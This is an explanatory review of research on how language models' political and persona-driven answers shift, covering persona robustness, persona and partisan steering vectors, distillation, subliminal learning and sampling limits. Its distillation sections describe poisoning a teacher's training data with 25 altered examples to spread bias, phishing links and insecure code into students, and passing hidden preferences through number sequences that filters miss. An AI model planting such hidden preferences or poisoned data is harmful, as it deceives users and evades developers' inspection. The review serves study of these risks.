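Model family affects how consistently a model plays a persona far more than how much its answers differ between personas. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured the two separately in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. None of the questions are about policy positions, but liberals and conservatives tend to answer them differently.

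Each model rated every question from 0 to 5 as each of 100 personas, ten times over, which makes 30,000 answers per model. In simplified form, the two measures are

$$R = \frac{1}{\bar{u}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{q=1}^{30} s_q$$

Robustness, R, depends on ū, the average standard deviation of a model's ratings when the same persona answers the same question repeatedly. Susceptibility, S, is the average of s_q across questions, where s_q is the standard deviation of the personas' mean ratings on question q. If a nurse persona always gives 4 and a soldier persona always gives 2, the model is perfectly consistent within each persona but still susceptible. Like coverage, S does not measure whether ratings move in an intended direction.

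| Model | Robustness | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.3 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.3 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 9.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 |
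| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.1 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 3.3 | 0.92 |

Robustness varies more than thirtyfold across models. A typical repeated rating varied by about 0.01 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3 points in Grok 4. Model family explains 96% of the variation between models (on a logarithmic scale, which reproduces the published figure), and size has no systematic effect. The two Claude models differ greatly from the rest, but family still explains about 89% of the variation without them.

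Susceptibility varies much less, and the evidence about its causes is weaker. The first version of the paper reported a clear size effect, with larger models in a family more susceptible. The current version calls the trend mild, and neither size (p = 0.150) nor family (p = 0.137) has a statistically significant effect. It also omits the GPT-5 models and adds two Llama 4 models.

The trend is hard to establish because the individual pairs are inconsistent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were clearly more susceptible than their smaller versions, but the two Claude models were equally susceptible, and Grok 4 Fast was more susceptible than Grok 4. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 are the same size but differ by 0.10 in susceptibility, about as much as GPT-4.1 nano and mini. A family effect is also possible. Family accounts for roughly half of the variation in susceptibility, but with six families and 15 models,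 more than a third would be expected by chance.

Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines robustness, because developers differ so much in it, and that pretraining determines susceptibility, because most models learn from similar text. They tested no base models, so both inferences remain hypotheses. They also conjecture that Claude's robustness comes from constitutional training, in which a model critiques its own answers against written principles. They think this may teach the model to represent different moral outlooks more precisely.

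A simpler explanation is that some models put almost all their probability on one rating. Post-training often narrows a model's answers in this way, and R would then be high regardless of what the model had learned about morality. Whatever the explanation, a model with high robustness can still be swayed by personas. Claude gives nearly the same answers every time it plays a given persona, but its susceptibility is close to the average, so a new persona changes its answers about as much as it changes other models' answers.

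### Persona vectors

A model's internal activations might reveal more about its susceptibility than its family does. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, a way to find traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in those activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open-weight models.

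To find a vector, the researchers tell a model to show a trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another. They average the activations at a given layer over each set and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

D⁺ contains the answers with the trait, D⁻ contains those without it, and h(x) is the average activation over answer x. The researchers then ask ordinary questions, with no instruction about the trait, and add αv to the activations while the model writes. A larger α makes the intervention stronger. If the trait becomes stronger, the direction affects the model's behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

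A language model rated the strength of each trait from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points under the strongest steering. They call it steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. They call it intractable if it starts low and barely changes, or if the model being steered won't produce the examples needed to find the steering vector.

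| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | Average gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10, 6, 1 | 18.4 | 10, 6, 1 | 11.6 |
| General style and personality (19) | 16, 3, 0 | 21.4 | 7, 7, 4 | 11.3 |
| Primary teaching (8) | 2, 6, 0 | 8.1 | 1, 7, 0 | 3.7 |
| Carrying out tasks (9) | 0, 9, 0 | 3.8 | 0, 9, 0 | 2.4 |

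OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gained less than Qwen3-8B in every group. Its counts also leave out one general trait, because the model refused to supply examples of it. gpt-oss-20b is a mixture of experts and Qwen3-8B is dense, but they also differ in developer, size and post-training, so Zeng and colleagues call differences between the two models exploratory.

Some of the difference also arises because more of gpt-oss-20b's general traits were already strong at the start, so they had less room to rise, just as a left-leaning model has less room to move left. The experiment also had no control with random vectors of the same length, which would show how much any vector of that length changes the answers.

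None of the 53 traits is a political stance. Sycophancy is perhaps the closest, since a sycophantic model tends to adopt the user's position, and both models could be steered on it. The results don't show whether a vector for a political stance, such as support for free markets, would behave the same way.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

At least one model has a separate direction in its activations for political affiliation. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and recorded the activations after each of its 32 layers. For each layer, Tam trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the party of a tweet's author from the activations alone.

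Tam scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet ranks as more Republican than a randomly chosen Democratic one. Chance is 0.5. The first five layers scored between 0.53 and 0.70, and the AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and stayed above it. At layer 18, it was 0.935 on held-out tweets. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, and many of the tweets have no political content, but the activations seem to contain more partisan information than the model's answers do.

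Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one, which is roughly how persona vectors are computed, gave an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer. A persona vector for partisanship might therefore miss much of what a trained probe can find. But the best direction for telling tweets apart isn't necessarily the best one for changing answers.

Tam then pushed the activations at layer 18 along the probe's direction while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage after a push to the left, and with a warning to taxpayers after a push to the right. Some completions changed only in style, and some contained invented quotations from real politicians on the matching side. The push also changed the answers to a question about where to move in the United States. Portland and Seattle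 appeared after a push to the left, and Omaha and Tulsa after a push to the right. Car recommendations hardly changed.

The method didn't always reverse a stance. For example, completions about repealing Obamacare opposed repeal whichever way the model was pushed. Tam gives examples but doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts changed sides, so the results show that the direction can influence a stance but not how reliably. Removing the direction didn't make every answer neutral, which suggests that the model also represents partisanship elsewhere.

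The paper also argues that the model infers a user's politics and adjusts its answers accordingly. Neither experiment tests that claim, because the probe was trained on data from tweet authors and the steering changed activations directly.

### Do internal measurements predict which model gives way?

These measurements show that a direction inside a model can change its answers, but not yet which of several models will shift most under a prompt or after fine-tuning. Tam studied one model, and Zeng and colleagues studied two, without comparing the vectors' effects with those of persona prompts or partisan training.

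The case for prediction is better within a single model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors in earlier work predicted and controlled the personality changes produced by fine-tuning on narrow data. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering with a vector v if it adds a constant αv to the activations. This equivalence holds only in that special case, since fine-tuning can change a model in many other ways. Even if a vector predicts which dataset will change a given model most, it may not predict which model a given dataset will change most.

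Models are also harder to compare because the same value of α does not put the same amount of pressure on each. Their activations differ in scale, and the most effective layer was usually the 20th in Qwen3-8B and the 15th in gpt-oss-20b.

A model's unsteered answers may be almost as informative as vectors for some purposes. Zeng and colleagues used each trait's strength before steering to predict its category, and were correct for 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b. The prediction is partly circular, because that initial strength is part of each category's definition. The categories also describe how traits respond to vectors, and traits may respond differently to prompts.

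Llama 3.1 8B has a clear partisan direction, but it followed Bernardelle and colleagues' political label, barely reacted to Bianchi's, and often refused Kabir's conservative persona. The weights were the same each time, so a predictor based on them alone would have made the same prediction for all three. A better predictor might measure how far each prompt moves the activations along the partisan direction.

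## What does distillation do to susceptibility?

Distillation can pass a stance from teacher to student, sometimes through training data that never mentions the subject. It is unclear whether distillation also makes the student's stances easier or harder to shift afterwards, because none of the studies below cleanly compares the same model with and without distillation.

### The DeepSeek result

The argument that distillation makes models more resistant relies mainly on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had the smallest gap of the four models in which Min and colleagues trained a negative stance. According to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), this model has the architecture of Qwen2.5 7B and was distilled from R1 using 800,000 curated examples.

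Distillation is only one possible reason for the small gap. None of the other three models was a Qwen model, so the cause could be Qwen's pretraining. The R1 examples also trained the model to reason at length, and reasoning before answering may make answers milder, however the model learned to do it. Answer style could matter too, because dry criticism may have been rated higher than blunt criticism. Finally, half of the model's difference from Mistral came from lower ratings on the control questions.

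Min and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four models, which also complicates the comparison because a rate that suits one model can be too high or too low for another.

To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers would start with three copies of the Qwen model that DeepSeek used. They would leave one unchanged, fine-tune another on R1's 800,000 answers, and fine-tune the third on Qwen's own answers to the same questions. The third copy would show how much of any difference comes from long fine-tuning itself rather than from R1's answers. The researchers would then train all three on the same negative examples and rate their final answers before and after this training.

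*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) has the closest published comparison. It had one model try to persuade another and measured the shift in the second model's answers as Jensen–Shannon divergence. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as the persuader, Llama 3.1 8B shifted by 0.048 to 0.054, depending on the personas, and a second copy of the distilled model shifted by 0.033 to 0.043. The distilled model shifted less, but this may be because the arguments came from a copy of itself and contained little that it wouldn't have written anyway.

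The difference is also small compared with the differences between model families. Mistral Nemo shifted by 0.216 to 0.246 and Phi-3 mini by about 0.26, so on this test the distilled Llama behaved much like an ordinary Llama. Qwen1.5 1.8B, which is unrelated to R1, shifted as little as the distilled model.

### When the teacher's answers contain the stance

A student model can learn a stance that its teacher's answers express openly. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured how much bias passes from teacher to student. They added 25 altered examples to a teacher's instruction-tuning data (0.25% of the total) and then distilled the teacher into a student. The attacker in this scenario has no control over the student's training.

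When the altered examples targeted a single task, the student gave biased answers 76.9% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the teacher. When the attack aimed to affect as many tasks as possible, the student showed the bias 6.0 to 29.2 times as often as the teacher on unseen tasks. These ratios don't show how common the bias was, since 1% in the teacher and 6% in the student would also be a sixfold difference.

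The student unsurprisingly copied the bias, which appeared in most of the teacher's answers on the targeted task, whereas the teacher had to learn it from 25 examples in about 10,000. The student may have shown the bias more often than the teacher because models tend to favour the most common kind of answer in their training data. Chaudhari and colleagues tested six kinds of bias, including advertisements, phishing links, insecure code and narrative manipulation, which was the closest to a political stance.

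Evidence on whether R1 passed its own political stances to its students is weaker. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) gave R1 an average partisanship score of 0.515, its distilled Llama 8B 0.402, and OpenAI's o1 and two Claude models 0.337 to 0.350. The distilled Llama scored between R1 and the other developers' models, which is consistent with it inheriting some of R1's partisanship. But the study didn't test an undistilled Llama, which might have scored the same.

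R1 censors its answers to some political prompts, and a student model could copy this behavior. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 censored its answers in similar ways but much less often. Part of that difference comes from how the prompts were chosen, because any other model would probably censor fewer of them than R1 did.

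### Learning a preference from numbers

A student can also acquire a preference from data that doesn't express it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed any output that referred to the preference, then fine-tuned a student on the remaining numbers without the system prompt. The student started as the same model as the teacher. When asked for its favourite animal, it named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

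*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and added politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 number sequences, and a control student trained on sequences from a teacher with no stated preference. In Qwen2.5 7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher was prompted to prefer Trump named him in about 78%.

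Preferences for politicians transferred significantly more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen refused 20% to 25% of the questions about politicians before this training, and fewer afterwards. But the study didn't test taking a position on policy, which is a much broader behaviour than naming a favourite politician.

The effect varied widely. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that preferred those animals. Gemma 3 4B was less affected than Qwen, and Ministral 8B hardly changed. Qwen's strong response counts somewhat against the idea that its pretraining explains the DeepSeek result, although training on numbers is very different from training on negative answers.

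A simple classifier did barely better than chance (AUC 0.53) at telling whether number sequences came from a teacher with a preference or from a control teacher, so a developer who inspected the training data would be unlikely to notice anything. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that students can also end up with a preference close to the teacher's but not identical to it. A test for one exact preference could therefore miss some transfer.

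### The one-step argument

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why unrelated data can have this effect. In simplified form, let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start with, and let L be a loss that falls as the preference for owls gets stronger. The teacher takes one small training step of size η_T, which changes its weights by

$$d = -\eta_T \nabla L(\theta_0)$$

This step also slightly changes the teacher's output on every other prompt, including a request for numbers. If the matrix J describes how the output on that request changes with each weight, the step changes that output by approximately Jd.

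The student now takes one step, of size η_S, to reduce the squared difference between its output on the request and the teacher's. Its weights change by

$$s = \eta_S J^\top J d$$

To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

$$d \cdot s = \eta_S \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. The loss on the owl preference changes by approximately

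$$\nabla L(\theta_0) \cdot s = -\frac{\eta_S}{\eta_T} \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \leq 0$$

The student's preference for owls therefore gets stronger or stays the same, even though the student has only learned to match outputs about numbers.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with J = (2, 1), and the teacher's step is d = (0.1, 0). The teacher's output rises by 0.2. With η_S = 0.1, the student's step is (0.04, 0.02), which is 40% of the teacher's change to the first weight, plus a change to the second weight that the teacher's step did not include. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, because if the student had started from other weights, where J = (−2, 1), the same difference in output would have given a step of (−0.04, 0.02), which moves the first weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's step.

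*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student learns only to match some extra outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, yet it still recognises digits better than chance.

The argument also assumes that the teacher and student each take only one small step, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. A teacher that moves further from its starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. Li and colleagues find that part of the alignment still survives over many steps.

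The proof also differs from the owl experiment in that its teacher changes weights, whereas a teacher with a system prompt changes only its activations. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt acts much like a vector added to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it generated the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. Undoing the change along the student's own vector removed more than half of the behaviour the student had acquired.

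Blank and colleagues' account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5 7B, students trained on numbers usually learned the preferences that the researchers could produce by adding the vector directly (rank correlation 0.75). A political stance might transfer in the same way if a single vector captures it well, but they didn't test political stances.

### Does the student need to start as the same model?

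In practice, the teacher is usually a different model from the student, as R1 was for Qwen. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which properties shared by teacher and student matter for subliminal learning, using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. A student counted as affected if its probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal was higher than every control student's. The last column shows the median increase in that probability over a matched control among affected students only, so the typical effect across all students was smaller.

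| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
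| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences transferred from teacher to student significantly more often than chance in every condition, so the two models don't strictly need to share initial weights. But transfer was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model. Sharing only the initial weights helped in Pythia but gave no advantage in OLMo over sharing only the training text.

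These students trained on numbers written by the teacher. Developers can also distil by having the student write text and training its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. With this method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs where the teacher and student had different base models. In 13 of the 30, it transferred more strongly than it did from a teacher with the same base model as the student.

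Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities reflect its preference even when the text doesn't. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many places where the student writes something else. Tang and colleagues tested a version of this method that excluded animal names from the comparison. Transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. A filter that removes political text from the training data could therefore miss a stance that reaches the student through probabilities for political words.

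Text on many subjects may also transfer preferences between models better than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found such transfer when the prompts covered many subjects. R1's 800,000 answers are much closer to such text than to random numbers, but none of these studies measured what those answers transferred to Qwen.

### A fragile effect

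Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer depends heavily on the rank (size) of the LoRA update. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

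Changing the system prompt after training also removed most of the effect. At rank 32, the student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers under Qwen's default system prompt did so in 12.9% without a system prompt. A stance acquired this way might therefore not appear in a service that uses its own system prompt, although a student could learn the stance under that prompt.

Researchers disagree about how far the effect depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent, which applies one learning rate to every weight. Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, but in a much smaller base model. Blank and colleagues saw transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, but Nief and colleagues did not.

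These disagreements make it risky to call a model immune. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that whatever makes Ministral different could help developers avoid the problem, but they trained it only at rank 8. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred only weakly in Qwen at rank 8 but strongly at rank 64, so Ministral might also respond at another rank.

### Good teachers and receptive students

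A model's ability to pass on a preference is separate from its ability to acquire one. Tang and colleagues paired saved copies of the same Pythia model from different points in pretraining, using each copy as both teacher and student. They gave each copy one score as a teacher and another as a student. Multiplying the teacher's score by the student's, with a correction for how close together the two copies were in training, accounted for about 95% to 98% of the variation in preference transfer through numbers.

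With distillation on probabilities, models could pass on a preference earlier in pretraining than they could acquire one. A checkpoint from step 2,000 could pass a preference to later checkpoints but acquired almost none from them, even though the later checkpoints had stronger preferences. Weak transfer therefore doesn't show that the student is resistant, because the teacher may be poor at passing on preferences.

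Transfer between models of different sizes also depends on direction. The 160-million-parameter Pythia's preference transferred to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, but little transferred from any of them to it. Developers usually distil from a large model into a small one, which is the direction that produced little transfer here. This result comes from one very small base model and a preference for bears, so it doesn't show whether a distilled chat model would pick up as little of a political stance.

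## How far do results from a few models generalise?

Most results so far describe the tested models well but are weak evidence about language models in general. Researchers have collected a very large number of answers from a few models, many of them closely related. More answers make the estimate for each model more precise, but they don't show whether other models behave the same way.

### Seven models and 260 million answers

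Bernardelle and colleagues collected more than 260 million answers. Their comparison of large and small models still has only seven cases, because size differs between models and not between answers. If m models each answer as n characters, the variance of the average shift is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the shift between models and σ is its standard deviation between characters within a model. Adding characters reduces only the part that contains σ.

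The four small models moved 1.36 to 3.71 points on the social axis under the right-authoritarian label, with an average of 2.39. That average has a standard error of 0.52 points because of differences between models, whereas differences between characters alone would give a standard error below 0.002. Using 2,000 characters instead of 200,000 would leave the total standard error at 0.52.

The paper's confidence intervals reflect only the differences between characters. For Llama 3.1 70B, the label's social effect has a Cohen's d of 4.32, with a 95% interval from 4.30 to 4.33. Another 200,000 characters from the same source would probably give almost the same value, but another model of similar size might not, as Qwen2.5 72B's value of 5.71 shows. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge that significance tests are of little use with so many characters, and they interpret the results by the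 size and direction of the shifts.

### From 1 in 35 to 1 in 4

Coverage is the share of the compass that a model's characters reach without a political label. It was higher in all three large models (37%, 46% and 49%) than in any of the four small ones (14%, 17%, 26% and 35%).

Suppose that size made no difference and that the models were independent and exchangeable, which means that before the test there was no reason to expect any of them to rank above another. The three large models would then be equally likely to take any three of the seven places in the ranking. The number of possible sets of places is

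$$\binom{7}{3} = \frac{7!}{3!\,4!} = 35$$

and only one set puts the large models in the top three places. Chance would therefore produce this result 1 time in 35, or 2.9% of the time.

But the seven models aren't independent, since the two Llama 70B models are versions of one model and Zephyr derives from an earlier Mistral. Mistral and Zephyr are also the two oldest models and have no large counterparts, so their low coverage could reflect their age or their developers' methods rather than their size. Only Llama and Qwen allow a comparison between sizes within a family, and in each the larger model would have an even chance of coming out ahead if size had no effect.

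| What counts as a case | Small | Large | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 4 | 3 | 1 in 35 |
| The two Llama 70B models count as one | 4 | 2 | 1 in 15 |
| Mistral and Zephyr also count as one | 3 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Only families tested at both sizes | 2 | 2 (in pairs) | 1 in 4 |

Two pairs can't give a probability lower than 1 in 4, however large the effect of size is, so that result doesn't mean that size has no effect. Holman (2007), in *Approximately Independent Features of Languages*, describes the same difficulty in linguistics, where tests that compare five or six continents reach statistical significance only if the effect is very large.

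The result also depends on the choice of measure. When Bernardelle and colleagues measured the characters' mean distance from their common centre instead of coverage, the three large models ranked third, fourth and fifth of the seven. A researcher who tries several measures is more likely to find one that happens to separate large models from small ones by chance.

### Related models

Linguists have dealt with related cases for much longer. Languages with a common ancestor share features, so ten related languages with the same pair of features may be evidence of only one historical event. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes this as a fundamental problem in biology and anthropology too. In *Computational Typology* (2025), the number of distinct sounds in a language appeared to correlate with its population size, but the correlation disappeared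 at the level of individual languages once the analysis included their ancestry. A correlation between whether a language uses prefixes or suffixes and whether it uses prepositions or postpositions remained after the same check.

For language models, a standard formula from survey sampling gives a rough idea of how much relatedness matters:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family on the measure being averaged. The result is the number of unrelated models that would estimate the average equally well. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models, four from each of two families. These would count as eight unrelated models if ρ were 0, 3.2 if it were 0.5, and two if it were 1.

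The value of ρ can differ between measures, even for the same models. Costa and colleagues' 15 models count as about five for robustness, which is nearly the same within each family, but as about nine for susceptibility. (These figures use a ρ estimated from the published results and a weighted average of the family sizes.)

One unusual model can also change the estimate considerably. Of the 31 models that Ruiz and colleagues tested, 27 come from five families. For their scores on expressing political opinions, those 27 are equivalent to about 15 independent models. Without Gemma 3 1B, the remaining 26 are equivalent to only about nine, because that model's very low score makes models within a family look less alike than they otherwise would.

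Models from different developers can be alike too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. In the larger comparison, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the smaller comparison, the figures were 60% and 33%.

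In the larger comparison, a shared developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the analysis controlled for these factors. In the smaller comparison, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. The best models from competing companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

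Some relationships between models aren't public. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of cases where both were wrong, but Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

The correlation is also high for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts is about as good as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

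These correlations can't simply replace ρ in a study of susceptibility. They show that models make similar mistakes on individual questions, but two such models could still differ in how far a persona moves them. Confusing or mislabelled questions can also lead unrelated models to the same wrong answer.

Training several models on the same data may make them more alike. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) fine-tuned several language models to classify financial text and found that their errors were widely correlated. The four models that Min and colleagues trained on the same 200 question-and-answer pairs may therefore have become more alike.

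### Estimating the effect of size

Relatedness makes an average over models less certain, but it helps with comparisons within a family, because whatever its members share cancels out. A regression can use this by giving each family its own starting level:

$$y_{ij} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log_{10} N_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here y is the susceptibility of model i in family j, N is its number of parameters, α_j is the family effect, and ε is the remaining variation. The slope β_j is the change in susceptibility when a model has ten times as many parameters.

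The uncertainty depends heavily on the assumption that the slope is the same in every family. Under that assumption, the five Llama and Qwen models give a slope for coverage of 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 32. If the slopes can differ between families, there are only two to average, 15 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. Their average is 19, with an interval from about −30 to +67. These are rough calculations from very few models.

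That assumption is doubtful. Gemma 2 went against the average trend in Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, and Ruiz and colleagues found a clear decline with size mainly in Qwen3.5. Debevc and colleagues tested four sizes per family, which describes each family much better than testing two. That still gives only two slopes, one for each family, and they don't claim a general scaling law.

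### Models missing from the samples

The detailed studies of size and fine-tuning mostly use open-weight models, which researchers can retrain and whose answer probabilities they can read directly. These models suit some research questions. For example, Ruiz and colleagues studied what someone running a covert influence campaign could do, and such a person might prefer a model that runs on a private computer. Their results are less informative about the commercial assistants that most people use.

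There is less evidence on closed models. Bernardelle and colleagues ran a small trial on GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, which they treat as exploratory. The audits by Bućan and colleagues and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cover more commercial models, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None of the studies discussed here tested the most capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had in autumn 2026. Results from smaller models may not apply to those models, especially since the effect of size is uncertain.

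Base models are also rare in these samples, and reasoning modes are poorly covered. Ruiz and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and excluded models that didn't allow this.

Debevc and colleagues compared Qwen 3 with and without reasoning, across four model sizes and six persona conditions in English. In all 24 comparisons, the model's positions varied less between prompts when it reasoned first, and the area they covered on the political compass was typically about half as large. The average position also moved 0.33 points to the economic left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). A study without reasoning may therefore exaggerate how much wording matters and place the model at a slightly different position.

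The confidence interval for that leftward shift comes from resampling models rather than answers, which is appropriate for a claim about models in general. But all four models belong to one family. The two modes also used different sampling settings and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the shift.

### Personas, propositions and languages

The 200,000 characters in Bernardelle and colleagues' study don't represent any population, and the mix of themes is arbitrary. About 11.5% of the characters belong to the history theme, 11% to politics and 8% to software, but fewer than 5% to farming and food. Since answers differ between themes, a different mix could change the average position even if the model stayed the same.

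In the check with 20,000 characters from Nemotron-Personas-USA, the larger models still had the wider spread, although the distributions weren't identical. This supports the finding about coverage. But these characters are also synthetic, and the check didn't include political labels, so it doesn't show whether a right-authoritarian label would move the new characters equally far.

The propositions are also a small sample. Debevc and colleagues report that 77% of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers were right-leaning under the authoritarian-right persona, with a standard error below 1 percentage point. That error applies to new wordings of the same 18 economic propositions. If we treat those propositions as a sample of all possible economic questions, the standard error could be as high as 10 points.

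A few propositions can also account for much of a result. In Bernardelle and colleagues' study, most of the differences between themes came from a few propositions, especially on regulation and on whether things such as land and drinking water should be for sale. The Political Compass Test has changed little since 2001, so it leaves out newer disputes, and its centre isn't any country's average public position. A model that readily changes its answers about land ownership may change its answers less readily on a subject the test omits.

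The evidence is better for languages. Debevc and colleagues asked the questions in 14 languages and found that the personas usually kept their relative positions, even though the scores moved. The scores moved about as much in Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian as in French or German, so the shifts weren't simply larger in languages with less training text. The separation between personas therefore isn't peculiar to English in these two model families. But a translated questionnaire still covers Western political divisions, and the results don't show how a model would respond to a persona defined by, for example, caste politics in India.

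### Targets, compressed copies and versions

Min and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment ranks models using a single public figure, whom they do not name. The ranking might differ for another target, because models start with different tendencies on different subjects. For example, a model that easily becomes hostile to a singer might be harder to turn against a vaccine. Min and colleagues also audited five models that had not undergone this fine-tuning, looking for uniform, atypical answers. The strongest cases for Mistral concerned Tesla, vaccination and surveillance, while those for GPT-4o concerned climate and gender, and those for Llama 2 concerned atheism, surveillance and immigration.

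Researchers often run large models as quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Debevc and colleagues tested 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of all eight of their models and found that the number of bits mattered less than any other factor they varied. On the social axis, its effect on Qwen 3 32B wasn't statistically significant. However, their largest model had only 32 billion parameters. Ruiz and colleagues used quantised copies of some much larger models, including the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, so part of the apparent effect of size in their study could come from quantisation.

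Sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable answer, can also affect model families differently. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, lowering the temperature had little effect on the larger Gemma models' results but made the larger Qwen models much more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Comparing the two families at temperature zero could therefore give a different result from comparing them at a normal setting.

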